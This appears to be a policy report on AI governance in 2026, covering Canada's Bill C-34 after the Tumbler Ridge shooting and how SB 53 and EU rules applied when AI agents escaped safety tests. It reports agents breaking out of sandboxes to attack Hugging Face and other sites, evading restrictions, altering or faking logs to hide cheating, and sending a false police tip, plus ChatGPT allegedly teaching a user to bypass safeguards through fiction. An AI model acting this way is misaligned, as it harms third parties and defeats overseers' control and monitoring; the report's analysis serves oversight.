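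Rewriting a promise is more honest than secretly ignoring it, and is sometimes right. Timing helps distinguish a sensible correction from an attempt to avoid complying. A company that changes a rule years before the rule could affect it is probably responding to better evidence. It deserves more suspicion if it loosens the rule in the month it first has to comply, as Anthropic did with its rule on insiders.

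Developers are still making vague promises. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a complete, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it could work towards them for a decade without either keeping or breaking its promise.

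### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation worldwide. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. Members had to adopt the codes, but in the programme's early years no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

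King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants, adjusting for each plant's size and type of business and for the toxicity of the chemicals. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not cut their emissions faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they cut them more slowly. King and Lenox thought that some companies had joined to improve their reputation and left the effort to others.

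The whole industry became cleaner during those years, so without the comparison, the association could have credited Responsible Care with the improvement. Supporters of AI pledges make a similar inference when they point out that testing became more common after companies signed.

The rest of the Responsible Care result applies less well to AI developers. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, most of them unknown to the public, so a member that lagged behind could go unnoticed. There are only a few frontier developers, and journalists, rivals and their own employees watch them closely. The first companies to sign the AI pledges also seem to be more careful than those that signed later, whereas Responsible Care attracted the firms that polluted more. But an AI company may lose far more by waiting a month than a chemical company loses by fitting a filter, so the temptation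 to cheat could be greater.

American law required large chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could judge the promise by figures that did not come from the programme. Nobody has an equivalent figure for frontier AI.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Neither more scores based on public documents nor more expert ratings would settle whether developers keep their voluntary commitments. In one such set of ratings, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges these commitments to be the weakest institutional design among six ways of governing AI. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

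In a better study, researchers would save the text of a promise on the day a company made it and write down what would count as keeping it, so that a later revision could not change the test. Evaluators inside the company would check its records, including for security promises that it cannot safely discuss in public. If evaluators repeated the 30 White House questions this way, they could tell how many of the zeros reflected secrecy and how many reflected inaction.

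Researchers would also need a comparison to find out how legal force affects whether developers keep their promises. They could compare OpenAI's two frameworks, one written to meet legal requirements and another that goes further. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors to check the first, and embedded evaluators could check the second over the same period. If OpenAI followed 95% of the first and 60% of the second, the threat of penalties might explain much of the gap. The rest could come from OpenAI having put the promises that were easier to keep in the first.

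The most informative case would be a company that delayed a model it was ready to sell, with a rival about to launch, because a clear promise required it to wait. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points to follow its mission. Outsiders could test that claim if Anthropic published the date and cost of each delay and the written commitment, if any, that required it.

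## OpenAI's pledges to Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and Bill C-34

In February 2026 OpenAI made several pledges to the Canadian government after a ChatGPT user committed a mass shooting. Less than four months later the government introduced Bill C-34, which addresses many of the same issues. But the bill does not settle when a company must tell the police about a user, which is the question that started the dispute.

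### The banned account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required before referring a user to the police.

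Families of the victims, who are suing OpenAI, give a different version of events, alleging that the company rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). If they are right, OpenAI's monitoring identified the risk, but its decision-makers chose not to notify police.

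On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself. Johnson (2026), in *'Barbie with a body count'*, reports that the victims were her mother, her brother, five students and an education assistant. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed, and gave the account to the police.

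Four federal ministers, including AI minister Evan Solomon, met OpenAI on 24 February. They warned that the government would legislate if the company did not change its practices quickly. O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

### What OpenAI promised

The letter contains four pledges:

1. *Police referrals.* OpenAI will work with the Canadian government and experts to keep strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police. This includes how it assesses "imminent and credible risk" and how open it is about its referrals.
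2. *Police contacts.* It will establish direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement, so that its referrals arrive quickly.
3. *Local help.* It will do more to direct users in distress to support in their own country or region, such as a local helpline, when it knows where they are.
4. *Repeat offenders.* It will get better at detecting banned users who return, and give priority to those who pose the highest risk. It will also periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag potential violence.

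O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria so that it could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. O'Leary did not say in the letter whether OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it had already banned. If the new criteria took effect early enough, such a review might have alerted the police to this user before the shooting.

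Sam Altman also agreed, in March talks with Solomon and with David Eby, British Columbia's premier, to involve Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and policing in reviewing high-risk Canadian cases, and to apologise to Tumbler Ridge. He apologised in a letter to the town in April.

The apology is the easiest of these promises to check. Canadian police forces would also know whether they have a direct contact at OpenAI. Changes to the referral criteria are harder to verify, because the company could change one word and claim to have strengthened them, or tighten them considerably without anyone outside noticing. The February letter sets no deadlines and names nobody to check the results, so most of its pledges are too vague for the public to judge whether OpenAI has kept them.

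### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada had no AI law. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, as did an online harms bill. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, takes much of its structure from the online harms bill, including a "duty to act responsibly" and a digital safety commission. The earlier bill covered social media, and C-34 adds rules on chatbots.

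The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. It explains in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that it did so because "voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace" with online harms.

#### Which chatbots it covers

The bill, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), covers AI systems that hold human-like conversations through a website or app open to the public in Canada. It applies only if people can also use the system to simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. ChatGPT is covered even though OpenAI sells it for many other purposes, because the definition depends on what users can do with a system.

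To be covered, a chatbot must also have a large number of users, which regulations will specify. The government can designate a smaller chatbot if it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

This differs from the compute thresholds in California and Europe. C-34's duties could apply to a small company's "virtual companion" but would not apply to a frontier model that its developer uses only internally. The bill does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework. For catastrophic risks, Canada still relies mostly on pledges such as the Paris Call, which it signed in November.

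#### The duty to act responsibly

The operator of a regulated chatbot must take "adequate" measures against two risks. One is that the chatbot will communicate harmful content, which includes incitement to violence, terrorist material and content that encourages a child to self-harm. The other is that it will behave harmfully by:

- posing as a human being;
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice on that basis;
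- manipulating users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people or from reality;
- encouraging suicide, self-harm or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

The bill lists factors for judging whether a social media company's measures against harmful content are adequate, such as their effectiveness and the size of the service. It has no such list for chatbots. It also protects social media users against measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately" limit their expression, but does not extend that protection to chatbot users.

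Under the crisis rule, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It must then direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is open at that moment and lets the user talk to a person.

Operators must also give users a way to flag failures, provide a contact person for complaints, and build in features to protect children.

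#### Safety plans, the commission and penalties

Each operator must submit a digital safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission and publish a version of it. The plan covers the operator's assessment of the risks, its measures against them, and its evidence that the measures work. It must also set out the operator's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about potentially deadly users, and the number of times it has notified them. The public version leaves out the circumstances of each notification.

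The commission would have three to five full-time members. It could summon witnesses, send inspectors and order an operator to comply. Accredited researchers could get access to some of the data behind a safety plan but not to the conversations themselves, so this access would not have let them find the Tumbler Ridge chats.

The maximum penalty for a violation is C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage is the same as in the EU's AI Act. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so the possible total grows quickly, but the commission must consider the operator's ability to pay. An operator that disobeys an order or misleads the commission can face prosecution, with fines of up to 5% of revenue or C$20 million. An operator is not liable if it proves that it took due care to prevent the breach.

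The bill also lets an operator make a binding promise by giving the commission a formal undertaking. The commission then drops any penalty proceedings over the same conduct, but breaking the undertaking is both a violation and a criminal offence. OpenAI's February letter was not binding in this way.

#### What the bill leaves to regulations

Regulations will settle how many users a chatbot needs before the bill applies, which kinds of chatbot are exempt, what features chatbots must include for children, and when safety plans are due. They can also add to the list of harmful behaviours and to the required crisis measures. The law firm Osler warns in *Bill C-34 at a glance* that nobody will know the precise scope until draft regulations circulate.

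The government defends this as a way to keep up with new risks and technology, but it also delays the rules. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that the government itself estimates the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules. If the bill became law in April 2027, the first rules might appear between April and October 2028, more than two years after OpenAI's letter. Until then, Canadians would depend largely on the company's pledges, which could take effect immediately.

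### The pledges and the bill compared

| What OpenAI promised | What Bill C-34 would require |
|---|---|
| Strengthen its criteria for telling the police | No duty to tell the police; the commission must issue guidelines on when companies should |
| Consider how open it is about its referrals | A duty to report the number of referrals and any criteria for making them |
| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | No duty; the guidelines will cover how to send information to the police |
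| Direct users in distress to local help | A stricter duty to interrupt the conversation and offer a service with a human being |
| Detect banned users who return | Nothing specific |
| Reassess the thresholds for flagging violence | Nothing specific, though operators must assess whether their safety measures work |
| Involve Canadian experts in reviewing high-risk cases | Nothing; the commission must consult the police and the Privacy Commissioner on its guidelines |

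Bill C-34 turns OpenAI's pledge on local help into a duty more demanding than what the company had offered, and its pledge on openness into a duty to publish figures. The bill does not require most of what OpenAI promised to do about dangerous users.

In other areas the bill goes well beyond the pledges. OpenAI did not promise Canada that ChatGPT would never encourage violence, pose as a therapist or manipulate lonely users. It also did not offer to let a regulator inspect its records or fine it.

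#### Telling the police

The bill requires the commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is much lower than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for in June 2025, and a user might meet it without naming a target or a date.

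But the penalties apply only to breaches of the act, its regulations and the commission's orders, so ignoring a guideline is not a violation. An operator could use its own criteria instead, disclose them in its safety plan and face no penalty.

The commission might still be able to require police referrals, because the bill lets it make regulations on what operators must do when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. But OpenAI would have a good argument that this power doesn't cover referrals, since the bill deals with them separately, through guidelines, and orders a later review to recommend whether they should become compulsory. Parliament would have had little reason to ask for that recommendation if the commission could already impose the duty. The review need not begin until three years after that part of the act takes effect, and the minister has up to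 a year after the review is completed to present the report.

If the bill and its regulations had been in force in June 2025, ChatGPT would have had to interrupt any conversation in which the user expressed an intention to kill. OpenAI would also have needed adequate measures to stop ChatGPT from encouraging violence. Its reviewers would have had official guidelines, which would probably have favoured calling the police. An employee who disagreed with the outcome could have complained confidentially to the commission about ChatGPT's behaviour. But OpenAI could still legally have banned the account without reporting it, and would have had no specific duty to look for the second account.

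### The chats and the lawsuits

The public learned little about the conversations until September, when the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it described as exchanges between the shooter and ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine also alleged that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction.

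The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate bill.

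If the allegation about fiction is true, it exposes a weakness in the crisis rule. The rule applies when a user "expresses" an intention to harm someone, and a person who asks for a scene in a novel has not obviously done that. The duty to prevent a chatbot from encouraging violence would still apply, but the commission would have to decide what protection is adequate against users who disguise their purpose.

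In early December a federal judge in California refused to seal the chats as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Johnson found that the newly unredacted complaints describe conversations over several months about violent fantasies and possible targets. In one conversation, ChatGPT allegedly assured the user that it would not contact the police. The families' lawyers chose these extracts, and no court has yet ruled on what they prove.

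OpenAI faces 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Families of victims brought the first seven. People such as teachers and students at the school filed the other 30 in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province has since joined the litigation.

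#### OpenAI's defence

On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Since a 1976 case, California law has required psychotherapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI argues that it does not have the same "special duty". It has a point, since a therapist knows the patient and sees few of them, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The families can answer that OpenAI's staff had looked at this user and banned her. Victims and their relatives also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter, a claim that depends less on whether it had a duty to call the police.

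OpenAI's February letter could hurt the company in court. American courts generally do not accept safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, but that rule does not cover improvements made before the injury. If OpenAI had relaxed its referral criteria by the winter of 2025, the families could use this to argue that a better referral rule was already practical.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's conduct, claiming that the chatbot refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence that ChatGPT did not simply go along with her, but each refusal was also a sign that she was asking for things she should not have. If the recommendations of professional help did not work, that is a reason to doubt how much the bill's crisis rule would achieve, although the rule also requires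 an interruption and an immediately available human.

### Surveillance or safer chatbots

Critics of the February pledges object that they extend OpenAI's surveillance of its users and do little about the product. This is largely true of the letter. Three of its four pledges are about detecting users and reporting them to the police. The other, on local help, concerns what ChatGPT tells people, but it would not stop ChatGPT from encouraging a violent fantasy. People also tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and some may stop asking for help if they think the police could read their messages.

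Mass monitoring also produces many false alarms, because very few people plan murders. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A system that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag nine planners and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a thousand flagged users would be planning an attack. Human reviewers can remove most false alarms, but they have to read private conversations to do so, and they will still clear some planners and flag some innocent people.

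Supporters of referrals can reply that OpenAI already monitors its users, so its pledge mainly affects what it does with the worst cases. By June 2025 its staff had read enough of this user's messages to ban her, and referring her to police would have added a phone call. Better safeguards cannot replace referrals, because someone ChatGPT refuses can use another chatbot or an open-weight model.

This reply is convincing for cases that human reviewers have already judged serious. It is weaker as a defence of lowering the automated thresholds to flag more users, which OpenAI might do after the reassessment it has promised.

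Bill C-34 addresses part of the criticism, since most of its chatbot rules concern the product. It also states that it does not require operators to search their services for harmful content. This protects privacy but leaves the monitoring that found this account voluntary. A company that monitored less closely would find fewer dangerous users, have fewer difficult decisions to disclose, and perhaps face fewer lawsuits over what it knew. If Parliament later makes police referrals compulsory without specifying how closely companies must monitor, it will strengthen the incentive to monitor less.

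### The bill in December 2026

MPs debated C-34 in October, and the House of Commons heritage committee began hearings in November. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments succeed. Marc Miller, the minister in charge of the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when defending it before the committee and said he was "open to amendments".

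AI safety advocates want more from the bill. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it "an important first step" whose effectiveness depends on the details (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)). The committee could still add a duty to notify the police or a list of what makes a chatbot's safeguards adequate. But the most prominent disputes so far have been about other parts of the bill, particularly the ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content.

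## What the law required when AI agents escaped their tests in 2026, and what companies promised

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped safety tests and attacked the computers of outside organisations. OpenAI's monitoring had found the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the shooting, but that summer the company was slower to notice what its own agents were doing. California's SB 53 had been in force since January and the duties in the EU's AI Act since August 2025, so the attacks tested whether these laws make developers report serious failures.

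### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet.

On 8 July the agents began to find a way out of their test. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems to get them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

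OpenAI lists earlier warnings in the technical report it published in August. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test need not be stopped. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

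Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, connected its agents to the attack the next day, and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July.

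In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's later timeline gives each account some support, since the company's own tool raised the alert but information from Hugging Face helped establish what the agents had done.

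### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody had been hurt, so only the fourth, which covers deception, could have applied.

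The evidence that the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls is stronger now than it was in July. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating, and were explicit about this in their written reasoning. But it published that finding about two weeks after Snow gave the state's answer.

The clause does not cover tests designed to provoke the deception. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking against set targets, not to test whether its models would deceive the company or attack a third party.

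Arnold and Llerena considered the clause's last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. This attack caused far less than the casualties or damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the dangers in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A lawyer for the state could also quote OpenAI's own description of the agents' abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape".

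This design has the order backwards. To know whether it has to report, a developer must first judge whether a model deceived it and whether a catastrophe has become more likely, but officials need the report to help them answer those same questions.

Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have added little. If the deadline had run from 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists what such a report must contain, including the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. OpenAI's first announcement contained much more. The state would also have kept the report confidential.

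The summaries of internal risks that large developers send to the same office might have revealed more, but they are confidential too. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident the same way, so a similar attack might still not count once their reporting duties start in January 2027. New York's new office could make rules that require more. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, OpenAI would probably have had to report by about 23 July.

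All these deadlines also start when the company discovers or recognises the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report it. OpenAI received the alert that led it to Hugging Face six days after the main attack, and those six days don't count towards any of the deadlines.

### What Europe required

The attack fits the European rules better. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. The report was therefore due on 25 July. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. This does not establish whether the company filed a formal report with the EU's AI Office.

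OpenAI did file an incident report about the German wiki, though that incident fits the code's categories less well. In May, thousands of its agents that were allowed to read the site but not post on it got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips for their task. The public learned of OpenAI's role from a Reuters story on 4 September. Three days later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that officials had received an incident report and were investigating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The spokesperson's statement does not make clear whether OpenAI filed the report before the press found the story.

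In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

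Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

#### The research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and OpenAI's research model was never going on the market. The exemption lets laboratories experiment without first satisfying rules meant for products. It depends on what the developer was doing, regardless of how much damage resulted.

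The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate risks from *developing* them, and the Commission could argue, among other things, that this duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI could reply that the duty covers only models that eventually reach the market. On that reading, a company would have no duties to the AI Office under this provision for even its most dangerous model if it never released it.

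GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case for OpenAI. The company described only the other model as "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If it was on sale in Europe, any further tests of it came after it reached the market. But OpenAI attributes most of the attack to the research model.

The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI planned no such trial, so the phrase does not apply here, even though the agent was loose on the internet.

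The Commission may also have a problem with timing, because the attacks that prompted its requests took place before 2 August 2026, when its power to fine developers took effect. The duties were already a year old, so the Commission can argue that the companies were bound by them, but the companies can object to a penalty for conduct that predates the power to impose one. They could not raise that objection to a fine for giving misleading answers to the Commission's October requests.

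### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed later

Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and announced on 30 July that its models had also gained access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access.

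Anthropic at first reported attacks on three organisations. It later searched 481 million transcripts and now counts four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

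The mistaken setup only partly explains the attacks. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Anthropic also found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. That is reassuring about the model, but it also helps put the attacks outside SB 53, because a model that openly attacks a third party has not deceived its developer.

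On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misaligned behaviour and promised regular reports. Two months later Bonta alleged that the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may count different things, and many of the 80 cases may have been minor, but the larger figure became public only because of a state investigation.

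On 9 October, Anthropic further disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

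The false tip was plainly deceptive, but SB 53 covers deception only when a model uses it against its own developer. The tip also does not seem serious enough for any of the European code's reporting categories. Anthropic could not rely on the exemption for testing before release, because it had been selling Haiku 4.5 since October 2025.

| Incident | Who learned of it, and when? | Did SB 53 require a report? | Did EU law require a report? |
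|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki (May) | The public on 4 September, through the press; the Commission by 7 September | No | Doubtful |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | No, according to the state | Probably, unless the research exemption applies |
| Claude attacks outside organisations during tests | The public on 30 July; Anthropic also notified those affected | No | Probably, unless the research exemption applies |
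| Six further cases at OpenAI | The public on 16 September | Probably not | Depends on the case |
| Claude sends a false tip to police (July) | The public on 9 October | No | Probably not |

KQED points out that no law requires AI developers to tell the public when their agents escape tests, whereas California's data-breach law requires disclosure when a hacker steals personal information. Other developers' silence is therefore not good evidence that their agents behaved better. Meta has disclosed similar incidents, and The Brussels Times mentions one at the Chinese company Alibaba.

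### Investigations and lawsuits

American authorities have relied mainly on laws that are not specific to AI. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general and 14 others demanded an explanation from OpenAI. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. Reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission investigation had surfaced the day before, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

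On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta announced that the state was suing OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state is thus using OpenAI's safety assurances against it, though no court has yet tested the allegations.

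The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be small:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That is a fifth of the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The total would be far higher if the judge counted every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants a court order that could force OpenAI to change how it runs its tests. SB 53 does not provide for such an order against a company that breaks its framework, so the older laws give the state a stronger remedy.

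Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those include its Frontier Governance Framework, the company could still owe a fine under SB 53, even though it had no duty to report the attack. The state would have to find a specific promise in the framework that OpenAI broke.

None of these investigations and lawsuits had led to a penalty by early December.

### What the companies changed

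OpenAI and Anthropic made most of their changes without an order from any authority.

| What the company did | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised regular public reports of misaligned behaviour | Beyond the law | SB 53 and the European code require reports to officials, and only of serious incidents |
| OpenAI paused some training in August, and its most capable models in September | Beyond the law | No law in force sets a general rule for pausing; the European code requires a company to hold back if it finds a risk unacceptable |
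| OpenAI ended live internet access in frontier training, and Anthropic suspended it in internal tests | Beyond the law | The EU requires adequate security but does not prescribe this measure |
| Both companies extended their monitoring of agents | Partly required already | SB 53 binds a large developer to any monitoring it promises in its safety framework |
| OpenAI introduced safety cases | Partly required already | The European code requires a written justification of risks by the time of release, but not for every model a company uses only internally |
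| OpenAI let outside researchers study the Hugging Face attack | Beyond the law; Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 | Illinois auditors will check whether a developer complies with the state's act, which need not involve investigating a particular incident |

OpenAI's first pause, which Axios reported in August, stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The second began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and it requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. These measures slowed OpenAI's work, so they are more than public relations. But the company decided when to stop and when it was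 safe to resume, and no outside body had to agree.

Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, so it is not clearly a response to the escapes.

Ending live internet access during tests might not have prevented the July attacks. OpenAI's agents were already supposed to have no direct access and broke out anyway, and Anthropic believed its test environment was offline. Preventing attacks like the one on Hugging Face depends more on how securely the test environment is isolated than on a rule against internet access. The measure should do more to prevent cases like the false police tip, in which a model acts on a real website during a test.

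The new monitoring deals with that weakness more directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for agents probing their test environment aggressively or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. METR found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR began testing the company's systems. OpenAI reported in October that it now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

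Many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain the models through written instructions, according to METR's testimony to Congress (cited in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A model that tries to alter its own records might also try to mislead the system watching it.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the attack, which produced some of the best public evidence about it, including METR's finding that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the first warnings came in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, according to Mission Local. A regulator would most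 want to know about these two subjects, and if it had the power to investigate, it could examine them without OpenAI's permission.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September the sponsors of the three state laws also asked the leading companies for a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspects that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

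### What a first enforcement case would show

The AI laws have so far added less than the older laws. SB 53 did not require a report of the worst attack. Under the European rules, the Commission has received at least one incident report and was able to demand answers when it found the voluntary disclosures inadequate. A lawsuit under California's general laws could change how OpenAI tests its models.

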